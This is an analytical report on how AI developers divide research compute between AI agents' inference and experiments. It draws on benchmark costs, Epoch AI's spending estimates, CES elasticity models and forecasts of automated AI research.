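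By 2026, attempts at PaperBench had become much cheaper. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gave each agent 24 hours on an Nvidia H20 GPU. With GLM-5 as the model, inference cost an average of $4.90 and $54.90 per paper for two standard agents, and $12.20 for the paper's own system, AiScientist. If an H20 rents for $1 an hour, inference makes up 17%, 70% and 34% of the total cost, respectively. The more expensive standard agent did not consistently beat the cheaper one, and AiScientist beat both on papers where those two agents' scores differed. On a paper about image generation, for example, AiScientist scored 26%, against 10% for the cheaper agent and 13% for the more expensive one.

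In *MLExpert* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, won medals in 42% of the 22 easiest Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Each attempt had up to 12 hours on an H200. At $3 an hour, the GPU would cost up to $36 per competition, probably far more than the tokens of such a small model.

### Who chose the experiment budget

In all of these benchmarks, people decided how much experiment compute the agents got. The $47.76 in InferenceBench comes from running each agent 12 times for two hours on an H100. ResearchGym also limited the API budget. The resulting cost shares are useful for budgeting a benchmark run, but they don't show how an agent or an AI developer would divide its own budget.

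Within these limits, an agent also has no reason to economise. An InferenceBench agent that leaves a GPU idle for an hour loses only time, and using extra tokens doesn't lower its score. A developer with a limited stock of chips could give the idle GPU to another project or use it to run more agents.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built *RSIGym* for research on self-improving AI, and it leaves more of the decision to the agent. The agent works on an ordinary processor and buys training, testing and other services from a $500 budget. It pays for computing only while a service is doing work, so no GPU is reserved while the agent thinks. It can see the price of each call and decides how much to spend on creating data, training models and testing them. When Meng and colleagues doubled the budget to $1,000, results improved in three of the four cases they tested.

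The $500 covers these services but not the research agent's own tokens. An RSIGym agent therefore has a reason to think longer before each paid experiment, even when the extra thinking costs more than the experiment. METR's speedrun study charged tokens and GPU time to the same $10,000 budget, which is closer to the choice a developer faces, but its agents had 32 GPUs available the whole time.

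## What is known about the split inside AI companies

Unlike the agents in these benchmarks, an AI developer sets its own research budget and can move chips from experiments to agents if it expects better results. Its internal accounts would show how it split them, but the best public estimates only separate the final training runs of released models from all other research, so they count researcher inference and experiment compute together.

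### Epoch AI's estimates for three companies

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The dollar figures for final runs in the table are calculated from the estimated shares.

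| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Final training runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI took OpenAI's total compute spending from press reports and compared it with the estimated training cost of models released between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned little hardware at the time, so its cloud bills covered nearly all its compute. Another $2 billion or so was spent on inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the estimate.

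For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took research spending from the companies' stock-market filings. They matched it to models released one quarter later, because a company pays for research months before the model comes out. To price a final run, they started from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

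Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed a job achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training and a price of $1.50–3 per GPU-hour. On an H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.

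The simulation drew 50,000 combinations of these values. Each draw used the same price and utilisation for every model, so a wrong guess about either shifts a company's whole total. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, adds more uncertainty because the main text gives its utilisation as 5–20% and the appendix as 1–10%. The same amount of training costs five times as much at 1% as at 5%.

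The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have specific weaknesses. MiniMax published too little about its video model Hailuo 02 to estimate its training cost precisely, and the plausible range is $5 million to $51 million. If the Hailuo models' final runs are left out, final runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's total. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside compute suppliers. If the company also did research on its own machines, final runs took less than 12.3% of its full cost.

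### What the other spending contains

All three companies used more than three-quarters of their research compute for work other than final runs. Denain and Wu list this work as running experiments at various sizes, testing ideas before a large run, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never released. At OpenAI, it came to about $4.5 billion, including "derisking runs", which check that a training recipe works before the company commits to it at full size.

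A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide error bars, the data can't show whether the idea is right. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that both Chinese companies still spent far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying had not removed the need to experiment.

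None of these estimates separates out the inference used by AI research agents. A company that sorts its spending by purpose would include the agents' tokens in its research total, while one that sorts by type of workload might count them with customer inference. Language models also generate synthetic data, but this report counts that as experiment compute because human researchers would need it too. A tally of every token generated for research would therefore overstate researcher inference.

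Researcher inference was probably a small part of OpenAI's $4.5 billion in 2024, when agents could do much less of the work. The share could be quite different now. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times the 2024 total.

Even a very large workforce of agents would add a token bill that is hard to detect in a $50 billion budget. An agent in METR's speedrun study that spent its full $10,000 in five days used $1,000–3,000 of it on tokens. Ten thousand such agents working all year would use $0.7–2.2 billion of tokens at API prices, or 1.5–4.4% of the $50 billion. Their experiments would cost another $5.1–6.6 billion. Outside estimates of total compute are too imprecise to reveal a token bill that small. In an analysis of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI acknowledges that it lacks a great estimate of what each leading developer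 uses.

### Why dollars and computation differ

The estimates measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer arithmetic operations than a dollar spent on a final run. This is because engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy, while chips sit idle during experiments when code crashes and has to be fixed, or when one experiment can't start until another finishes.

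Suppose OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and its other research 15%, at the same price per GPU-hour. Final runs would then account for 9.6% of spending but a larger share of computation:

$$\frac{9.6 \times 30}{9.6 \times 30 + 90.4 \times 15} \approx 17.5\%$$

Generating tokens also tends to use chips less fully than training does, so researcher inference would look smaller relative to a final training run if a company counted operations instead of dollars. It is less clear whether inference would also look smaller relative to experiments, because both can have low utilisation. ASI-Arch's small training runs, for instance, took far longer than the arithmetic alone required.

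### What companies have disclosed about their agents

Google DeepMind has made the most specific statement about compute. On the company's podcast on 19 November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. The company has not disclosed how much of that compute the agents control, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) and Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026).

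Even if DeepMind published the figure, it would measure how much experiment compute the agents direct, not the share of compute used for inference. If DeepMind moved 1,000 GPUs from a human team to an agent that ran the same experiments, the compute directed by agents would grow by 1,000 GPUs. Total experiment compute would stay the same, and researcher inference would rise only by the agent's tokens.

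DeepMind's accounts of how much agents help also differ. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be accurate if agents sped up some stages without shortening the whole process, or if their contribution grew during the autumn. Kavukcuoglu also acknowledged that DeepMind was still far from a cycle that runs without people.

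Figures for the share of code written by AI are easier to find. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. This share is a poor guide to token use, because an autocomplete tool can write a line with a few tokens, while an agent may reread a large codebase many times before changing the same line. It also leaves out the cost of running the code, which in AI research can be far greater than the cost of writing it.

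The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI that Chan and colleagues quote are also about automating work rather than about compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that some exceptionally strong engineers now have AI do almost all their coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic's $18,000 total for the weak-to-strong project, described earlier, is a compute cost, but it combines tokens and training.

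### Which proposed metrics would show the split

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The table covers the five most relevant to compute or to agents' share of the work.

| Metric | What a company would record | Would it show the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Operations used for each activity, including experiments and internal inference | Yes, if the company classifies its workloads well |
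| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all research spending | No |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers | No |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, running experiments and directing or reviewing AI | No |
| AI permissions | Actions that agents may take with or without human approval | No |

The capital share has an obvious appeal, because companies already have the figures:

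$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{research compute cost}}{\text{total research cost, including labour}} \times 100$$

Compute's share of a company's research spending should rise as computing replaces paid human work. But this share combines spending on agents and experiments, so it can't show the split between them. It may also barely change at a company that already spends most of its research budget on compute.

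A hypothetical company that spends $5 billion on research compute and $1 billion on labour and other costs has a capital share of 83%. If it adds $500 million of agent inference, the share rises to 85%. If it takes the $500 million from experiments instead, the share stays at 83%, although agents now use a tenth of its research compute. A larger training run or more expensive chips could raise the share more without any automation.

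The distribution of compute would be much more useful. Dividing internal inference by the sum of internal inference and experimentation would give inference's share, measured in operations. Dividing internal inference by headcount would give inference per researcher, which approximates token spending per person. Chan and colleagues think companies could collect the data fairly easily, since they already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure.

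Classifying the data would be harder. Chan and colleagues suggest using one program to label jobs on the computing cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents. Each company would still have to decide whether to count an experiment that consists of model calls, or an agent's short test before a full training run, as inference or experiment compute. Two companies could decide differently and report different shares for identical research. Changes over time within one company would be easier to interpret, provided its definitions stayed the same.

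The data would also be commercially sensitive, because rivals could learn from them how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. These totals would show whether agents were using a larger share of research compute, but could hide a company that was far ahead of the others. Companies might also understate their automation to avoid government intervention, so outside checks would matter.

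### What company totals and small systems can each show

Company totals include work that papers on automated research leave out, such as abandoned projects, unreleased models and tests of whether a promising method still works at a larger size. Published systems usually stop much earlier. ShinkaEvolve is an exception because it also tested its new training penalty on larger models.

The totals also reflect how OpenAI chose to use its hardware. It could have spent more of its $5 billion on final runs and less on preparing for them. Because companies make this choice, their data are useful for studying how readily research labour and compute can replace each other, although OpenAI's researchers were mostly human in 2024.

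Small systems are far more informative about the cost of a single idea than a company's annual total. AlphaLab's records link an API bill to 50 experiments, and Prime Intellect's campaigns give tokens and GPU-hours for the same work. Researchers can also repeat a small study with a different model or without one of its steps, then see how the cost and the result change. A company's annual total combines thousands of projects, with no comparable measure of what each one achieved.

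The 10–30% inference share from METR's runs can't simply be applied to OpenAI's $4.5 billion to estimate its spending on researcher inference in 2024. That would give $450 million to $1.35 billion, but people did most of OpenAI's research that year, and its experiments included models far larger than the 124-million-parameter one in the speedrun. An agent may need about the same number of tokens to propose a change to a small model as to a large one, but testing the change on the large one can cost thousands of times as much.

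## How a fixed stock of compute would best be divided

A simple economic model can show how a developer should divide its chips between AI researchers and their experiments to produce the most research. In the model, L is the amount of AI labour, in hours of work of a fixed quality, and E is the number of experiments of a standard size. If each experiment takes one unit of compute and each hour of AI labour takes p units, a developer with C units in total faces the constraint

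$$pL + E = C$$

The term pL is researcher inference, so the inference share is pL/C.

The ratio p falls when a better language model does the same work with less compute, and also when experiments get larger. If an advance halves the compute needed for both inference and experiments, p stays the same and the developer can do twice as much of each. This allocation model leaves out human researchers and assumes that every chip can run either inference or experiments.

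### When the best share doesn't depend on price

The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for combining inputs:

$$R = L^{\alpha}E^{\beta}$$

R is research output. Using 1% more AI labour raises it by about α%, and running 1% more experiments raises it by about β%. Since E = C − pL, the developer needs the value of L that maximises

$$\ln R = \alpha \ln L + \beta \ln(C - pL)$$

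Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{L} = \frac{\beta p}{C - pL} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{pL}{E} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{pL}{C} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The best share of compute to give to inference is labour's exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. This share does not depend on how much compute each unit of AI labour requires or how many chips the developer has.

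Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.6, so that the best inference share is one-third. If p then halves, the same chips supply twice as much AI labour and research output rises by 23%. Each inference chip now supplies more labour, but because the developer already has more of it, an extra hour adds less to output relative to extra experiment compute. These two effects cancel exactly, so the best inference share stays at one-third.

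Research output falls only slightly when the inference share is moderately far from the best one. With these exponents, an even split produces 5% less research than the best split, and an inference share of 10% produces 17% less. A developer could therefore stay some distance from the best split without noticing much loss.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies the same reasoning to how a company divides compute between training a model and serving it to customers. In one example, using ten times more training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 100. The best split is then two-thirds training and one-third inference. A company that starts with 150 units of each can get the same performance from about 189 units of training and 95 of inference, a total of about 283 instead of 300. A company that starts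 with 200 units of training and 100 of inference already has the best split, so it can't save any compute by changing it.

*Compute Allocation for AI Discovery and Search* (Rybin, 2026) gives an example from chess programs. Doubling the compute for training adds about 26 rating points, compared with 110 for search during a game and 3 for exact methods such as endgame tables. The best shares of compute are proportional to these gains, so about 19% should go to training, 79% to search and 2% to exact methods. Rybin conjectures that every class of search problem has fixed best shares, but has proved this only for some simplified models.

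Rybin's conjecture is about growth in the total budget. Even if the shares of compute going to inference and experiments stay fixed as a developer buys more chips, they could still change when AI labour gets cheaper.

### When the price changes the split

A more general formula lets the ease of replacing one input with the other vary:

$$R = \left[a L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

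This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labour and σ is the elasticity. When σ is close to 0, AI labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and as σ rises further, each input can more easily replace the other.

At the best split, one more unit of compute adds the same amount of research in either use. Otherwise, the developer could gain by moving a chip. A unit of compute buys 1/p hours of labour or one experiment, so

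$$\frac{a L^{-1/\sigma}}{p} = (1-a)E^{-1/\sigma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{L}{E} = \left(\frac{a}{(1-a)p}\right)^{\sigma}$$

Multiplying both sides by p gives the ratio of inference to experiment compute:

$$\frac{pL}{E} = \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma} p^{\,1-\sigma}$$

The exponent 1 − σ determines the effect of cheaper AI labour. The table starts with an even split (a = 1/2, p = 1) and then lowers p 13-fold. The last two columns compare the new amounts of labour and experiments with the old ones.

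| σ | Ratio of inference to experiments | New inference share | AI labour | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 3.6-fold | 22% | 5.6 times as much | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | unchanged | 50% | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 2 | rises 13-fold | 93% | 24 times as much | one-seventh as many |

At σ = 0.5, agents that need less compute soon produce more ideas than the available experiments can test. Experiments become the scarce input, so the developer moves chips from inference to experiments. The agents still do 5.6 times as much work as before because each hour of work takes much less compute.

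At σ = 2, agents can replace many experiments with more thinking, for example by predicting results or getting more information from each run. So when the price of inference falls, the developer moves chips from experiments to inference.

Comparing programs with the same random seed let Prime Intellect's agents use fewer training runs, but more thinking could not have shortened the training jobs in the ten-week architecture project.

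### An estimate from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that AI did no significant research work before 2025, so they count only human labour. Applying their estimate to AI labour therefore means also assuming that it substitutes for experiment compute as readily as human labour does.

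The method relies on changes in price. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher, and the size of that response reveals σ:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a fixed amount of computation. The constant differs between companies to allow for lasting differences in how they work. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by 41% at σ = 0.5 and quadruple at σ = 2.

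Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook. They took wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They had no annual figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of each company's training compute, a ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

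This version gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But it treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, although the models that researchers wanted to improve had become far larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. If T is training compute, the number of these frontier experiments is proportional to K/T, and the equation becomes

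$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T$$

In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, adding researchers would not help without more frontier experiments.

The two versions also disagreed in the robustness checks:

| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
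|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative price predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. Adjusting for better algorithms would lower the estimate in this way. If algorithms make each experiment cheaper, the effective price of compute has fallen further than the rental price, so the same growth in compute per employee was a weaker response to the fall in price.

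The best division of compute depends heavily on which of the two main estimates of σ is right. If the same amount of AI labour needed one-thirteenth as much inference compute, the best ratio of inference to experiment compute would rise nearly 60-fold at σ = 2.58 and fall 13-fold at σ = 0.

### Why the two versions disagree

In both versions, compute's share of research spending grew while the share spent on wages shrank. The versions differ on whether what the companies were buying had become cheaper or more expensive.

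The price of a fixed amount of computation fell steeply relative to wages, so if companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, they were probably using it in place of labour. But the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. By that measure, a growing share would probably mean that companies couldn't do without these experiments.

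Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The total-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The assumption that research compute (K) is always one-third of training compute (T) weakens both versions. It means the first version measures how training compute per employee responded to prices. Companies greatly increased their training compute over this period, at least partly because larger models worked better. The equation may therefore count as substitution some growth that would have happened anyway.

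The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version. If K/T is always one-third, every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so one of the two inputs being studied never varies in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

The ratio is also doubtful for 2024 itself. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, described earlier, implies that other research used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than one-third as much. The two figures may classify the same work differently. An error in the ratio would affect σ only if the size of the error changed over time.

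Wages and rental prices are imperfect measures of what companies paid. An investor may supply chips on special terms, and much of a researcher's pay may be in shares whose value is hard to predict. Hiring also takes existing staff's time, so fast growth costs more than the wages alone. The staff counts include people who do no research, which affects the estimate if their share of the workforce changed.

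The paper's 27 observations (the date ranges it lists add up to only 25) come from just four companies, so they contain much less information than 27 independent observations would. The companies faced similar chip prices and increased their training compute over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The usual margins of error are also unreliable with so few companies.

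### How large an experiment has to be

Much of the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, the size of the largest models hardly matters and total compute is the better measure. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson's guest essay for Epoch AI, treats the crux as whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training compute grows. Small experiments could easily miss such changes.

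Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued against treating frontier experiments as the limit on progress. Training runs grew so much faster than the world's supply of AI chips that the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell over the previous decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is a reasonable objection to σ = 0, but it doesn't rule out moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have partly offset the decline in experiments.

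Forethought's own range for σ is about 0.83 to 1. (It uses a different parameter, ρ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ, and puts it between −0.2 and 0.) The reasoning starts from the most that unlimited labour could achieve with a fixed number of experiments. When σ is below 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

This limit is about 6 at σ = 0.71, a value close to a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and 32 at σ = 0.83. Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and make all software more efficient, while a factory has few comparable options. Forethought also expects σ to be higher over longer periods, because a developer would reorganise its research around the methods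 that make the best use of abundant labour.

These are judgements rather than measurements, but if Forethought is right, the best split responds only weakly to price. At σ = 0.83, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI labour would lower the inference share only from 50% to 39%, and at σ = 1 the share would not change.

The CES function may also be unsuitable, because the elasticity may not stay constant over large changes in the ratio of labour to capital. Forethought points out that studies of other industries often cover only about a twofold change in this ratio, whereas AI could multiply research labour many times over.

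A LessWrong post, *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, objects that the function is static because it describes how much research a developer gets from its inputs today, but not how today's discoveries make labour and experiments more productive later. This objection matters more for forecasting how fast progress will be than for choosing the split. If all discoveries are equally useful for later research, the developer should still produce as many as possible at each moment, and the formula still gives the best split for the current price. The formula would fail if some research did much more than other research to make later work more productive.

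### Newer work has not settled the value

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings on labour and experiment compute inconclusive.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to describe how easily one research task can replace another. The 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. All the compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers, so no experiments compete with them for chips. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute among uses to future research.

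### What would reveal the elasticity

If an AI company published its inference share, that figure alone would not be enough to find σ, even if the company had chosen the best possible split, because the weight on labour is also unknown. For example, if the share is 20% and p is 1, σ could be 0.5 with a weight on labour of 6%, 1 with a weight of 20%, or 2 with a weight of 33%.

An input's share of a company's spending can still show how much that input contributes at present. Cunningham and colleagues prove that when a company minimises its costs, and doubling all inputs doubles research output, each input's share equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. If the company is not minimising its costs, the share at least indicates how much the company believes the input contributes. But a single share gives no information about σ, which describes how those gains change as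 the mix of inputs changes.

Following the share over time helps estimate σ only if the weight on labour stays the same. If p fell 13-fold and the ratio of inference to experiments rose 3.6-fold, the formula would give σ = 1.5. But the same rise would fit σ = 1 if better models had raised the weight on labour from 20% to 47%. Both p and the weight would probably change together, because new models are often cheaper for a given task and can also do tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

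In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The growth could mean that AI labour had become cheaper and was replacing experiments, that agents had become capable of more of the work, or that OpenAI had previously used them too little. Each explanation is compatible with a different value of σ.

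Changes in prices or budgets that are unrelated to the models' capabilities would provide better evidence. A company could give all its teams the same model but charge randomly chosen teams different internal prices for tokens and GPU time. If the teams spent their budgets sensibly, researchers could estimate σ from their responses. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

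Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their results. This would work even if teams were bad at dividing a budget, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

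The managers' answers could reveal σ if we multiply the gain from doubling labour alone by the gain from doubling compute alone, then compare the product with the gain from doubling both. If they are equal, σ is 1. A smaller product suggests that labour and compute are complements, and a larger one that they are substitutes. With equal weights and a twofold gain from doubling both, the product would be 1.8 at σ = 0.5 and 2.1 at σ = 2, a difference that managers could easily miss when guessing. With tenfold increases, the products would be 3.3 and 19, compared with 10 at σ = 1.

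Trials with AI agents could test two levels of inference compute and two levels of experiment compute, with the higher level of each ten times the lower. Repeating each of the four combinations five times would take 20 runs. If the most expensive run cost $10,000, the limit in METR's speedrun study, the whole trial would cost less than $200,000. The trial would need a benchmark that agents couldn't max out with more of just one input. Otherwise, having more of both would add nothing, and the inputs would look like substitutes even if they were not.

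## Whether present ratios support forecasts of the future split

Until somebody runs such trials, forecasts of how a developer will divide its compute have to rely on judgement. Most published forecasts imply that once AI does most of the research, inference will take roughly 10–30% of the combined compute for inference and experiments. METR's speedrun agents fall in the same range, as they spent 70–90% of their money on experiments and the rest on inference.

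This agreement only weakly supports the forecasts. The forecasters did not start from the costs of working research agents, and some of them reused each other's numbers. Ordinary changes in how agents do research could also change the measured ratios by a factor of ten.

### One-fifth for the AI researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies to judge how much full automation would speed up research. Each company has total compute equal to 10 million H100s for a year.

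| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix, after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year of work by AI researchers that are 50 times as fast as people. By this argument, anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp does. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

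The split is an assumption in this argument, not a result. One-fifth of the chips run the AI researchers, so each researcher gets

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{5}}{200{,}000} = 10 \text{ H100s}$$

That leaves 40 H100s per researcher for everything else. At $2.50 per H100-hour, running one researcher would cost $25 an hour and the other chips would cost $100. These amounts are close to those for METR's agents, which each used about $8–25 of tokens an hour and had 32 H100s. But METR's agents mostly adjusted settings, while AutomatedCorp's researchers match the best people in the field at 50 times their speed. The thought experiment therefore assumes that the same money will buy far more research labour, and that the developer will still spend about the same share of its budget on it.

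Inference that takes one-fifth of all compute could be a larger fraction of research compute, because the rest may have to cover training runs and customer use as well as experiments. If training and customers took 37% of the total, experiments would get 43%, and inference would be 32% of research compute.

### The forecast published with AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how the leading company in that scenario would use its chips, starting from OpenAI in 2024. The table gives three uses as percentages of the company's total compute, followed by the inference shares they imply. The last column counts synthetic data as experiment compute, which is this report's convention.

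| Period | Running AI researchers | Experiments | Synthetic data | Inference share, without synthetic data | Inference share, with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 4% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 2025 | 3% | 5% | 20% | 38% | 11% |
| 2026 | 4% | 6% | 20% | 40% | 13% |
| Early 2027 | 6% | 14% | 27% | 30% | 13% |
| Late 2027 | 6% | 35% | 22% | 15% | 10% |

The inference share falls during 2027 on either count, as AI takes over the research. Dean keeps the AI researchers at 6% because giving them more would leave the company with abundant research labour and too little compute for experiments. This is the reasoning behind an elasticity below 1, although Dean doesn't estimate one.

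Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess, and later evidence matches it only roughly. Before internal coding inference at OpenAI grew 100-fold in 2026, it used at most 1% of the company's research compute. Dean's figures for 2025 imply about 4% for all research automation, so the forecast was probably too high at first. Because inference has grown so fast since then, the forecast could now be too low.

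The starting figure for experiment compute is also doubtful. Dean assigns 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and only 4% to experiments, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of research compute. Some of this gap must come from differing definitions, since a large run that never becomes a product can count as either training or an experiment. Counting such runs as experiments would lower the inference share further.

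The forecast and the thought experiment are not independent. Greenblatt and Lifland use basically the same number and speed of AI researchers as *AI 2027*, although Greenblatt reports getting similar numbers separately.

A commenter in an online discussion of research automation expected developers to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference. That would limit inference to about 17% of the total, and the commenter thought its share could be much lower if long reasoning did not matter. In the discussion's example, fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generating tokens a quarter of the time would cost about $400,000 a year. If the person managing them also had 2,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, the GPUs would cost $35 million a year, and inference would be about 1% of the total.

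### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give a company 900 times as much research labour.

Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. But they also expected AI labour to get more from each experiment by removing subtle bugs, stopping bad runs early and choosing the smallest useful scale. They disagreed widely about how much this would help:

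| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 1.5–3 times |
| 2 | Some gain, but less than from removing bugs | More than from removing bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2–4 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2–5 times | "massively" faster | 2.5–10 times |
| 5 | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 3–10 times |

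The middle columns refer to the experimental part of a project. The last column compares how long a given amount of progress would take with and without the copies.

None of these answers is a forecast of the split, because the interviewers gave the copies their own compute on top of the company's normal supply. The answers can still suggest one with some further assumptions. Suppose research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula and doubling both inputs doubles output. If 900 times as much labour speeds up progress between 2 and 20 times, which is Forethought's summary of the answers, labour's exponent lies between

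$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 900} \approx 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln 20}{\ln 900} \approx 0.44$$

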